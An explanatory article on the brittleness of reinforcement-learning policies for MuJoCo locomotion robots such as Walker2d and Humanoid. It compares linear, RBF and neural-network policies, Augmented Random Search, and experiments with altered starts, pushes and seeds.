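# Brittleness of continuous-control policies to changed starting states and physics

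## What do the MuJoCo locomotion tasks ask of a policy, and what do they hold fixed?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In continuous control, each decision is a set of real numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints. Much of the research uses a handful of simple simulated robots that hop, walk or swim in a physics engine called MuJoCo. A policy is the rule that turns the robot's observed state into motor commands. Policies reach very high scores on these tasks, but many of them fail when the robot starts in another pose, when somebody pushes it, or when its mass or the friction under its feet changes. Researchers call such policies brittle. The tasks they were trained on don't include most of these changes.

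### Walker2d in detail

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) computes how jointed bodies move under gravity, motor torques and contact with the ground. DeepMind acquired the engine in 2021 and made it free, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. OpenAI popularised the locomotion tasks through its Gym library. The foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes as a standardised platform for this kind of research. Algorithms from 2017 and from this year are therefore tested on nearly the same robots.

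In one MuJoCo locomotion task, described on the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the policy controls a flat figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. The figure moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but never sideways. Its state consists of positions and velocities. The policy receives 17 numbers from that state, which leave out horizontal position: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. It outputs an action made up of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The policy can be a neural network, though a matrix multiplication is enough to score well.

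MuJoCo then computes the next state. Its documentation describes a numerical integrator that advances the state by one fixed timestep, which is 0.002 seconds in Walker2d. The policy acts once every four timesteps, or 125 times per simulated second. The dynamics are the function that gives the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Masses, friction, motor strength and the engine's contact model are all part of $f$.

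After each action the robot collects a reward:

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for still being upright. The fraction is forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a penalty for effort, which can never exceed 0.006 because there are only six torques. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, lasts at most 1,000 actions, or 8 seconds. The score is the sum of the episode's rewards, called the return. A walker that stands still for 8 seconds scores about 1,000. To score 5,000, it has to average roughly 4 metres per second without falling. The formula has no term for a natural gait or for the ability to recover from a stumble.

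Each episode begins from a state $s_0$ that the program draws at random from the start-state distribution, $\rho_0$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the average reward per step, and many algorithms discount later rewards. In every version the expectation depends on a particular $\rho_0$ and $f$, so a high $J$ is evidence only of how well the policy performs under those two.

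### Six robots and their starts

Most of the experiments include five other robots alongside Walker2d. Swimmer is a chain of three links that uses the fluid's friction to move through a two-dimensional pool. Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with one leg. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running animal with one front leg and one back leg. Ant is a three-dimensional robot with four legs, 75 centimetres tall and a little under a kilogram. Humanoid, also three-dimensional, has arms and legs and has to walk forward as fast as it can without falling over.

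The table gives the default settings from the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*, *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages, and those for Walker2d. Each episode starts from one fixed pose, and the program adds a small random number to every position and velocity. The documentation calls the size of this noise "reset_noise_scale". It is given in metres for lengths and radians for joint angles, with conversions in brackets.

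| Robot | Motors | Noise on positions | Noise on velocities | Episode ends early if | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | uniform, ±0.1 (10 cm, 5.7°) | uniform, ±0.1 | never | 40 s |
| Hopper | 3 | uniform, ±0.005 (0.5 cm, 0.3°) | uniform, ±0.005 | torso height is below 0.7 m, torso tilt passes 0.2 rad (11.5°), or another state value leaves ±100 | 8 s |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | uniform, ±0.1 (10 cm, 5.7°) | normal, standard deviation 0.1 | never | 50 s |
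| Walker2d | 6 | uniform, ±0.005 (0.5 cm, 0.3°) | uniform, ±0.005 | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso tilt passes 1 rad (57°) | 8 s |
| Ant | 8 | uniform, ±0.1 (10 cm, 5.7°) | normal, standard deviation 0.1 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m, or a state value is no longer finite | 50 s |
| Humanoid | 17 | uniform, ±0.01 (1 cm, 0.6°) | uniform, ±0.01 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 15 s |

(The foundation's overview page describes the noise as Gaussian. On the task pages it is uniform, except for the velocities of HalfCheetah and Ant.)

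Every Walker2d episode begins with the torso within half a centimetre of the same height, each joint within a third of a degree of the same angle, and the robot practically at rest. Its starting tilts cover half of one per cent of the range that the task permits. Hopper's cover 2.5 per cent, mainly because its permitted range is much narrower. Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant start with twenty times as much noise as Walker2d. For Ant, the program adds noise to the four components of the quaternion that represents the torso's orientation in three dimensions. Three of these components are zero before the noise is added, and a shift of 0.1 in one of them turns the body by about 11 degrees. Even so, Ant always starts upright and roughly facing the way it has to go.

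Early termination stops an episode once the robot leaves the permitted range, which affects the score as well as the length of the run. Humanoid earns a bonus of 5 per step for keeping its torso high enough, so a policy that only stood still for 15 seconds would score about 5,000. Swimmer and HalfCheetah have neither the bonus nor the rule. A HalfCheetah can finish its episode on its back, losing only speed. In Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, a fall ends the run, and the training data contain almost nothing about what to do after one. Ant's rule covers the torso's height but not its orientation, so an Ant that flips onto its back can stay in the episode.

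Rajeswaran and colleagues trace these choices to the history of the tasks. The robots came from model-based control, in which a planner has the equations of motion. To shape the behaviour of a learner without those equations, the benchmarks adopted what the paper calls "a very narrow initial state distribution and termination conditions". Rajeswaran and colleagues think the resulting idea of success is inadequate. A policy does visit many states besides the starting ones, since Walker2d starts at rest and may be in full stride within a second or so, but all the visited states lie on or near the paths that lead out of one small box of starting poses.

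### What never varies

Each task loads its robot from a single model file that sets the masses, limb lengths, motor strengths and friction. These values and the engine's contact model stay the same throughout training. The simulator is also deterministic, so the same start and the same actions produce the same motion. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) point out in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the only noise in such a program enters through its random seed. Learning algorithms commonly add random variation to the actions during training, which slightly widens the range of visited states but does not change the physics.

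A Walker2d policy can depend heavily on one set of physical constants without its score showing it. In versions 2 to 4 of the task, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement lists the correction, which sets both feet to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and takes more force to move. Policies from the older versions had learned to walk with a right foot that slipped more easily than the left.

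The main alternative to the Gymnasium tasks, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), also runs on MuJoCo. It varies the start state so that a policy cannot succeed by rote. Gymnasium's Hopper starts with only half a centimetre of noise, whereas the Control Suite's Hopper begins in a random configuration. The Control Suite also has no terminal states, so every episode runs for 1,000 steps, even if the robot falls and does not get up. A result for one collection's Hopper therefore does not carry over to the other's.

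Both collections keep the physics fixed. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes the Control Suite as a fixed set of tasks for benchmarking performance, and the suite's robots keep the same masses and friction from one episode to the next. Researchers still use the suite. *V-Simba* (2026) reports results on 18 of its tasks, leaving out the easy ones.

### Four different tests

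Papers on this subject use "robustness", "generalisation" and "overfitting" to describe at least four kinds of experiment, and readers can't easily compare the results without first distinguishing these experiments.

The mildest experiment draws new random seeds from the same start-state distribution. Zhang and colleagues train on $N$ seeds, test on $M$ others, and take the difference in average return:

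$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(s_0^{\text{train},i}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R(s_0^{\text{test},i})$$

Here $R(s_0)$ is the return from start state $s_0$, and $M$ is 100. In their Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball at a goal box whose position depends on the seed. Policies trained on one seed scored about −101 on the test seeds, compared with −53 for five training seeds and −50 for a hundred, so most of the gain came from the first few seeds. Ordinary training on the locomotion tasks uses far more than a hundred starts. The Walker2d policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues compared needed between 14,000 and 37,000 episodes to reach a good score. After that many starts from a range a fraction of a degree wide, a new start from the same range is very similar to those seen in training, so one should expect little or no gap.

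Widening the start-state distribution makes the test harder. Zhang and colleagues multiply the starting state by up to 100. In other versions, the walker starts on the ground or the swimmer starts facing a different direction. The physics is unchanged, but the robot may start in states it never reached in training.

Pushing the robot in mid-stride resembles widening the range of starting states. Rajeswaran and colleagues apply an external force to Walker2d and Hopper for half a second, or about 62 actions. Once the force stops, the old dynamics hold again, but the robot is left with an unfamiliar combination of pose and velocity. With a push, however, the experimenter chooses the force and not the state, so two policies that receive the same push can end up in quite different states.

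A change in physics, such as a heavier torso or a weaker motor, alters $f$ at every step, so the action that was right in a given state may now be wrong. One fixed rule from states to actions can in principle be right both before and after a push, but there may be no rule that is right for both the old mass and a new one, because the positions and velocities that the policy receives do not include the mass. Humanoid is an exception, since its 348 observations include the mass and inertia of its body parts. But the masses are constant throughout training, so a policy gets no practice in adjusting its actions to different ones.

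Only the test with new seeds measures overfitting in the strict statistical sense, which is the gap between performance on a sample and expected performance on the distribution it was drawn from. A wider start, a push and changed physics all test the policy under distribution shift, because the test situations come from a different distribution. The literature does not always make this distinction. Rajeswaran and colleagues call the standard training setup "prone to overfitting", although their evidence concerns pushes and altered starts. Zhang and colleagues do separate "within-task" from "out-of-task" generalisation. More training episodes from the same starts will close a gap between seeds, but they may never teach a swimmer to turn round.

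### When a failure counts as brittleness

We call a policy $\pi$ brittle to a changed condition $c$ if its expected return under that condition, $J_c(\pi)$, is far below its original return, $J(\pi)$, while some other policy $\pi'$ for the same robot keeps $J_c(\pi')$ high. If an experimenter disconnects the walker's motors, every policy fails, so the failure doesn't make any of them brittle. A swimmer that starts out facing backwards loses some time turning under any policy, so its return should be compared with the best return available from that start.

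The termination rules can hide this. Suppose someone tests a Hopper policy from a start with the torso tilted by 15 degrees. The default limit is 11.5 degrees, so the episode ends almost at once under any policy, and the low score is uninformative. A proper test requires lifting the rule. Rajeswaran and colleagues did so for their modified tasks and obtained walkers that get up from the ground. Since the body can get up, it is reasonable to call a standard walker brittle when it falls and stays down.

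The comparison policy does not need to match the original on the original task. It may well walk more slowly, in which case gaining robustness means losing some speed. When the physics changes, for example because the robot is heavier, training a policy on the heavier robot alone can show only that this robot is able to walk. To show that the original policy could have been ready for the change, we need a single policy that copes with both robots from the same observations.

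## How simple can a policy be and still score well?

In 2017, researchers usually trained multilayer neural networks on these tasks, and many credited the networks with the results. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried two far simpler policies to find out how much of that complexity a good score requires.

### A matrix, or a layer of random sine waves

Their linear policy multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant:

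$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(W s_t + b,\ \sigma)$$

The policy computes $W s_t + b$ and adds normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$ so that it tries different actions during training. For Walker2d, $W$ has 6 rows and 17 columns, so each torque is a weighted sum of the 17 observations plus a constant. The policy has 102 weights and six constants in total. It has no clock or memory. The walking rhythm comes from feedback through the body. A torque moves the thigh, and the thigh's new angle and velocity change the weighted sums that set the next torques.

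The RBF policy is slightly richer. It first turns the state into a list of random features,

$$y_{t,i} = \sin\big(\phi_i + \tfrac{1}{\nu}\, p_i^\top s_t\big)$$

and then applies a linear policy to the features instead of the state, $a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(W y_t + b, \sigma)$. Each feature $i$ has its own list of weights $p_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its own phase $\phi_i$, drawn from a uniform one. Both stay fixed throughout training. The bandwidth $\nu$ is roughly the average distance between two observed states, so going from one typical state to another shifts each sine wave by about one radian. These features approximate a radial basis function kernel, a measure of similarity that depends only on the distance between two states. One can also think of the RBF policy as a two-layer neural network whose lower layer keeps its random initial weights. With 500 features,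 which Rajeswaran and colleagues used on a harder version of Walker2d, training adjusts 3,000 weights.

They trained both policies with the natural policy gradient. The program runs the noisy policy for a batch of episodes and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the rest of the episode went than episodes usually go from that state. It then shifts the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. A small change in one weight can alter the robot's behaviour far more than the same change in another, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't account for this. The natural gradient corrects for it with the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, so every update changes the behaviour by about the same amount. One step size worked for every task, whereas the ordinary gradient was very sensitive to its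 step size.

The table gives each policy's final return without action noise, and the number of episodes it needed to reach 90 per cent of the linear policy's final return with noise. The networks learned by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a close relative of the natural policy gradient.

| Robot | Return: linear | Return: RBF | Return: network | Threshold | Episodes: linear | Episodes: RBF | Episodes: network |
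|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 325 | 1,450 | 1,550 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,120 | 13,920 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 3,430 | 11,250 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 4,390 | 36,840 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 3,580 | 39,240 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 5,280 | 79,800 | 96,720 | 87,000 |

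The linear policy beats the network only on Swimmer, though by a wide margin. It comes within one per cent on Hopper and Humanoid, and falls short by 6 per cent on Walker2d, 8 per cent on Ant and 14 per cent on HalfCheetah. The RBF policy beats the network on every robot except Ant, but with the noise left in, it leads only on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. A policy with fewer parameters does not always need fewer episodes. The network reached the Walker2d threshold in well under half as many episodes as the linear policy.

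The comparison has two weaknesses. Each figure for the simple policies is an average of only three runs, and the network scores come from the OpenAI Gym website as it stood on 24 February 2017 rather than from matched runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained their own networks, which matched published results, but they preferred the public figures as more objective. A difference of a few per cent in either direction is therefore uninformative. The main finding doesn't depend on such differences, because one good matrix is enough to show that a matrix can make Walker2d walk nearly as fast as a network does.

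### Augmented Random Search

The natural policy gradient is still fairly elaborate. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also simplified training, by doing it without gradients. Its algorithm adds random noise to the weights of a neural network, runs the altered networks, and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well. It matched TRPO on MuJoCo tasks, using up to ten times as much data.

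Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, applied this kind of search to linear policies and stripped it down further. A revised version, Mania, Guy and Recht's *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Their algorithm, Augmented Random Search (ARS), starts from a matrix $M$ full of zeros and repeats five steps:

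1. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$, with standard normal entries. These are the directions of search.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the matrix $M + \nu\delta_k$ and one with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number, and record the returns $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the top $b$.
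4. Move the matrix, using the step size $\alpha$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the $2b$ returns that remain:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

5. Update a running mean and standard deviation for every observation. The policy subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation before it multiplies by $M$.

In a hypothetical example, a robot has two observations and one motor, so $M$ is a pair of numbers, which starts at (0, 0). Both $\alpha$ and $\nu$ are 0.02, as in one of the paper's settings for Hopper, and ARS tries three directions and keeps two.

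| Direction | Return with $+$ | Return with $-$ | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 114 | 86 | 114 |
| (−1, 1) | 98 | 102 | 102 |
| (0.5, −1.5) | 60 | 70 | 70 |

ARS discards the direction (0.5, −1.5), which did badly both ways. The other four returns have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the update is

$$M = \frac{0.02}{2 \times 10}\Big[28\,(1,\ 0.5) - 4\,(-1,\ 1)\Big] = 0.001 \times (32,\ 10) = (0.032,\ 0.010)$$

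$M$ moves mostly along (1, 0.5), the direction in which the two returns differ by 28. If every return had been ten times as large, the standard deviation would have been too, so $M$ would have moved by the same amount.

That last property is the reason for the division. Once Humanoid walks well, a small change to the matrix can make it fall early, so the returns spread out. Mania and colleagues calculate that without the division, the steps would be a thousand times larger after 300 updates than at the beginning. Normalising the states puts observations with different ranges on a comparable scale. Without it, they could not train a linear policy for Humanoid. On Walker2d, ARS needed 392,000 episodes to reach a return of 4,390 with the division alone, 89,600 with normalised states as well, and 24,000 when it also discarded the worst directions.

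The ARS step stays bounded even when the returns are nearly equal and $\sigma_R$ is close to zero, because the differences $r_k^+ - r_k^-$ shrink along with $\sigma_R$ and their average size can never exceed twice $\sigma_R$. A referee, in NIPS's reviews of *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), was concerned that dividing by such a small $\sigma_R$ would throw $M$ a long way off. A milder problem remains, which is that when the returns differ only by chance, ARS still takes a step of normal length in a direction decided by chance.

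The matrices that ARS found scored very well. The highest returns, each an average over 100 episodes, were 365 for Swimmer, 3,909 for Hopper, 6,722 for HalfCheetah, 5,146 for Ant, 11,389 for Walker2d and 11,600 for Humanoid. Mania and colleagues knew of no higher published results for Walker2d and Humanoid. Training also took little compute. ARS reached a return of 6,000 on Humanoid in a median of 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors. TRPO took about a day, and Evolution Strategies took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors.

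Under Walker2d's reward formula, a return of 11,389 over 1,000 steps means an average forward speed of about 10.4 metres per second, starting from rest. This is the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record, so the simulated figure was probably not walking in any ordinary sense.

### Lucky seeds, odd gaits and the survival bonus

These returns are the best from many settings of the algorithm, each run with the same three random seeds. Because ARS needed so little compute, Mania and colleagues could also run the fastest-learning settings with 100 new seeds. About 70 per cent of the seeds produced a successful policy for each robot except Walker2d, where only 20 per cent did.

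Luck in the search for settings could explain the drop on Walker2d. The chosen settings had reached the threshold in 24,000 episodes on average over three seeds, but the search had covered more than a hundred combinations. If each seed succeeds with a probability of 0.2, all three succeed about once in 125 attempts, so the search was quite likely to turn up a lucky combination. Mania and colleagues similarly criticize the whole field for reporting how many episodes the final run needed and leaving out those used for tuning. The same caution applies to Rajeswaran and colleagues' three runs per policy.

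Some of the unlucky seeds produced policies that merely learned slowly. With others, ARS found Humanoids that hop on one leg, walk backwards, or travel in a swirling motion. Each of these odd gaits is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the matrix lower the return even though a much better matrix exists. Hopping on one leg reduces the return only by making the Humanoid slower.

The survival bonus creates another local optimum, because a policy learning to walk usually falls a lot at first, and every early fall forfeits the rest of the bonus. Mania and colleagues report that with the bonus in place, ARS found policies that stand still for a thousand steps. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. This makes the comparison with other methods a little uneven, because those methods were trained on the original reward.

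A Humanoid earns about 5,000 points by standing still, so Mania and colleagues regard thresholds such as the 5,280 of Rajeswaran and colleagues as meaningless for locomotion. If the Humanoid stays up for the whole episode, only about 1,440 of the 2017 linear policy's 6,440 points come from moving. The best ARS policy earned about 6,600 points from moving. Its total score was less than twice the 2017 policy's, but its robot moved four to five times as fast.

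### Linear policies against newer methods

Neural networks have improved greatly since then. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks* (Wong, de Nobel and colleagues, 2024) compares linear policies found by three classical evolution strategies with networks trained by two standard methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), over five trials each. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for five deep methods after one million steps, averaged over ten seeds. The table compares the best averages from both papers with the best ARS policies.

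| Robot | Weights in the matrix | Linear: best ARS result, 2018 | Linear: best evolution strategy, 2024 | Network: better of PPO and SAC, 2024 | Network: best of five methods, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 365 | 315 | 62 | – |
| Hopper | 33 | 3,909 | 2,913 | 3,620 | 3,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 6,722 | 4,873 | 14,662 | 17,433 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 11,389 | 2,545 | 4,003 | 6,096 |
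| Ant | 216 | 5,146 | 2,819 | 6,372 | 8,509 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 11,600 | 830 | 7,282 | 10,223 |

(The number of weights is for version 4 of the tasks, in which Humanoid has 376 observations.)

Comparisons across a row need care because the ARS column shows the best outcome of a large search on older versions of the tasks, while the other columns show averages. The amount of training also differs. ARS needed about 142,600 episodes to score 6,000 on Humanoid, which could be more than 100 million steps, while the 2025 methods used one million.

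Two conclusions hold despite these differences. First, more expressive policies score higher on HalfCheetah and Ant, at least compared with the matrices found so far. The gap on HalfCheetah was already visible in 2018, when Mania and colleagues listed returns of about 11,500 for SAC and 5,024 for ARS, both after ten million steps. Second, networks now learn from much less data. After one million steps, ARS had reached 894 on Walker2d and 2,345 on HalfCheetah, whereas TD7, one of the deep methods in the 2025 comparison, averaged 6,096 and 17,433. The 2018 claim that random search is as data-efficient as the best methods therefore no longer holds.

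On Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, however, the best linear policies still have higher returns than the 2025 averages. Linear policies can score much higher than the ones training usually finds, as the 2024 experiments on Humanoid show. The evolution strategies averaged about 830 after ten million steps, which means the robot fell early. Yet several trials produced a linear policy with a return of about 8,000, higher than the best SAC network in the study. Wong and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are easier than researchers had assumed.

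They also trained linear policies with PPO and SAC, mostly without success. On Walker2d the linear versions reached 490 and 766, although the evolution strategies show that much better matrices exist. This seems to conflict with the results of 2017, when a gradient method did find good matrices. The difference may be partly one of patience, since Wong and colleagues allowed two million steps on Walker2d and Rajeswaran and colleagues needed 36,840 episodes. There is an exception in Ant, where linear PPO reached 4,467 and PPO with a network only 2,904. (On Humanoid, linear PPO also came out ahead, by 3,561 to 2,490, but a robot that stood still would have beaten both.)

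When a standard deep method fails with a small policy, the policy may be capable of the task and the search may have failed to find the right weights. Researchers who need small policies still use random search for this reason. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units, because networks that small are hard to train with deep reinforcement learning. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses augmented random search (ARS) to train a controller modelled on the nervous system. ARS needs no gradients through the simulated neurons or the contacts with the ground, and it works easily with constraints such as fixing the sign of a connection.

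### What a high score is evidence of

A score is evidence of a skill only to the extent that policies without the skill score lower. The linear Walker2d policy has 102 weights, while a SAC network of the size that Wong and colleagues used has about 73,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that even a small push could knock their walkers over for good, yet their linear Walker2d policy scored within 7 per cent of the published network. A return of 5,500 is therefore almost no evidence that a policy can recover from a stumble, because a policy that can only repeat one gait is about as likely to achieve it.

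One NIPS referee accepted that ARS is simple but objected that Mania and colleagues had customised it for particular tasks, which weakened their case against the benchmarks. The referee thought the case would hold if plain random search had scored close to other methods. This is a fair criticism of ARS as a general-purpose algorithm, but it does much less to weaken the argument that simple policies can score well. The Walker2d policy is still a matrix, however much tuning went into finding it, and its return is an average over 100 fresh episodes.

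HalfCheetah is a better counterexample, since neural networks score more than twice as much on it as any linear policy in the table. But the task has no survival bonus, so a higher return can come only from more speed or less effort, and nearly all of the gain is speed. A return of 17,000 is good evidence that the larger policy has learned to run faster from the usual start, but it doesn't show how well the policy recovers from a push.

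Nobody knows the highest possible return on any of these tasks, which makes it harder still to judge what a score means. For this reason Mania and colleagues recommend adding a problem from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. Its next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The aim is to keep the state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$ small, with a quadratic penalty on each. When $A$ and $B$ are known, researchers can compute the best policy exactly, and under mild conditions it is linear, $u_t = K x_t$. They can then measure how far any learned policy falls short of it. They can also generate as many new instances as they like. Mania and colleagues tried ARS on an unstable example with three state variables. It found nearly optimal policies, but a method that first estimated $A$ and $B$ from data needed orders of magnitude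 fewer samples.

They also argue that a simulated task is one instance of a problem, and that an algorithm tuned on that instance may have learned little about the problem itself. They suggest using separate instances for tuning and evaluation. On the MuJoCo tasks, this could mean training Walker2d with one set of masses and reporting its score with another.

Linear policies can score well and still be brittle, as Rajeswaran and colleagues found with their linear and RBF policies. A linear policy may also fall short on harder tasks. When the same researchers changed Walker2d so that some episodes start with the robot lying on the ground, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. An RBF policy with 500 features did best, ahead of a neural network.

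Recent work adapts linear policies to harder problems. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), simulated characters in MuJoCo imitate recorded motions. The action is a linear function of the state at any moment, but a neural network supplies a matrix that changes over time. This approach produces smooth movement with little extra tuning or computation.

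Liu, Jain and Nguyen (2025), in *RANDPOL*, applied the RBF idea to a real robot, training a four-legged Unitree Go2 to follow commands for forward speed and turning. They drew the hidden layers at random, froze them, and trained only the final linear layer, which left 5,225 trainable parameters, compared with 377,241 for a PPO network. Including the frozen weights, the model has 459,525 parameters, more than PPO's. The policy worked on the physical robot without further training. In simulation, its reward was 21.8, compared with 31.4 for PPO, and its error in turning speed was almost twice as large, even though it used about twice as many simulated steps per training iteration. Liu and colleagues describe this as comparable performance, which is generous. They also varied the friction, the robot's mass and its starting pose during training, and pushed it at random, so the policy's success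 on the physical robot cannot be attributed to its simplicity.

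## What happens when the robot starts in another pose or is pushed?

Rajeswaran and colleagues' standard Walker2d policies walk very well from an upright start close to their usual gait, but a small push knocks the robot over and it can't get up. Similarly, the swimmer can't turn back if somebody turns it to face another way. The researchers call such policies "trajectory-centric" because they work only in the narrow region of states they visited in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues redesigned the tasks so that training would cover more states, then disturbed the robots to see what had changed.

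### Walkers that start on the ground

In the new walker task, some episodes begin with the robot lying face down. To score well, the policy has to learn both to get up and to walk, without losing one skill as it improves the other. The new swimmer and ant start out facing random directions, which makes turning worth learning. Rajeswaran and colleagues also removed every termination rule, so a fall no longer ends the episode.

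The reward had to change too. For Walker2d and Hopper it became

$$r = v_x - 3\,\lvert p_z - p_z^{\text{des}} \rvert^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed, $p_z$ is the height of the torso and $p_z^{\text{des}}$ is the height it ought to have. The survival bonus is gone. If heights are in metres, a torso that is one metre too low costs 3 points per step, as much as the robot would earn by moving at 3 metres per second. At half a metre too low it costs only 0.75, so the policy gains something from every bit of height, long before it can stand. The swimmer's reward contains a milder term for direction, $-0.1\,\lvert\theta - \theta^{\text{des}}\rvert$, which costs about 0.3 points per step when it faces exactly backwards.

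Finally, they made the robots weaker, heavier or both. A robot with enough power solves most of these tasks easily, and the changes also made the robots' movement more realistic.

With these changes, the linear policy, which had nearly matched the network on the standard walker, fell clearly behind both the network and the RBF policy with 500 features. The RBF policy's return rose with the number of features. The learning curves average only three runs each, so the order of the top two is less certain than their lead over the linear policy. Still, it is remarkable that a single matrix can encode both getting up and walking.

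### Pushes that were absent from training

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested robustness by measuring how far the disturbed robots travelled. They pushed the walker and the hopper along the direction of movement for half a second, and turned the swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees to either side. They had not pushed the robots during training, so any resistance had to come from the states the policies had visited.

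One of the three training setups kept the termination rules, another dropped them but kept the narrow range of starting states, and the last dropped them and varied the starting states. The swimmer has no termination rule, so it appears in only two versions. Varying the starting states gave the best results.

It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from the starting states. Rajeswaran and colleagues distinguish the three set-ups only by their starting states and termination rules, and do not say whether all three used the new reward and the altered bodies. If the first two used the standard reward and bodies, the set-ups differed in several ways at once. A penalty for low torso height, for example, creates a strong incentive to get up after a fall, whatever pose the robot started in.

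Measuring distance adds another ambiguity, because a walker can travel far either by never stumbling or by falling at every push and getting up a second later. Training with prone starts gives a policy practice at getting up. A hard push may be new to the walker, but it leaves it on the ground, where some of its training episodes began. The swimmer's test is even closer to its training, because both vary the heading.

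Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that more diverse starting states were enough, in these cases, to train robust policies. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a robot can recover from a fall or a wrong heading if its training includes such states and rewards it for leaving them.

### More seeds or a larger shift?

The modified tasks widened the starts in a few chosen directions. Zhang and colleagues instead measured two quantities separately: how many different starts a policy trains on, and how far the test starts depart from them. They trained neural networks with PPO on between 1 and 100 random seeds of Thrower, their task with the ball-throwing arm. For the test, they multiplied the starting state by a number $m$:

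$$s_0' = m\,s_0$$

The table gives the average return over 100 test seeds, rounded to whole numbers. All returns are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Training seeds | $m = 1$ | $m = 20$ | $m = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 |
| 2 | −75 | −78 | −85 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 |
| 10 | −54 | −57 | −71 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 |

The number of training seeds affected the return much more than the size of the shift in starting states did. Going from 1 seed to 100 raised the return by about 51 points, both with ordinary starts and with starts multiplied by 100. With either number of seeds, multiplying the starts by 100 lowered the return by about 9 points, and multiplying them by 20 lowered it by at most 4.

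More seeds raised the return by a similar amount everywhere but did not make the policy less sensitive to the shift. The loss at $m = 100$ was 9 points with one seed, 17 with ten and 9 with a hundred.

Much of this result is due to the task. The position of the box depends on the seed, so a policy trained on one seed has learned only one throw, and each additional seed trains it to aim at a different position. The multiplier is also a crude measure of difficulty because any coordinate that starts at zero stays at zero, so $m = 100$ is not necessarily close to a hundred times harder than $m = 1$. And an arm on a fixed base can't fall over, so the result may not apply to walkers.

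Training on 100 seeds helped less in two further experiments. Zhang and colleagues built a version of Thrower with five boxes, only one of which counts, and gave the policy a number identifying the right one. Here, 100 seeds no longer closed the gap between training and test. They also added random noise with a variance of 0.2 to everything the original Thrower policy observed. The score of the policy trained on 100 seeds dropped from −50 to −94, nearly five times the loss from multiplying the start by 100. The policy can correct its course after a displaced start, but the noise distorts what it observes at every step.

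### Taking over from another policy

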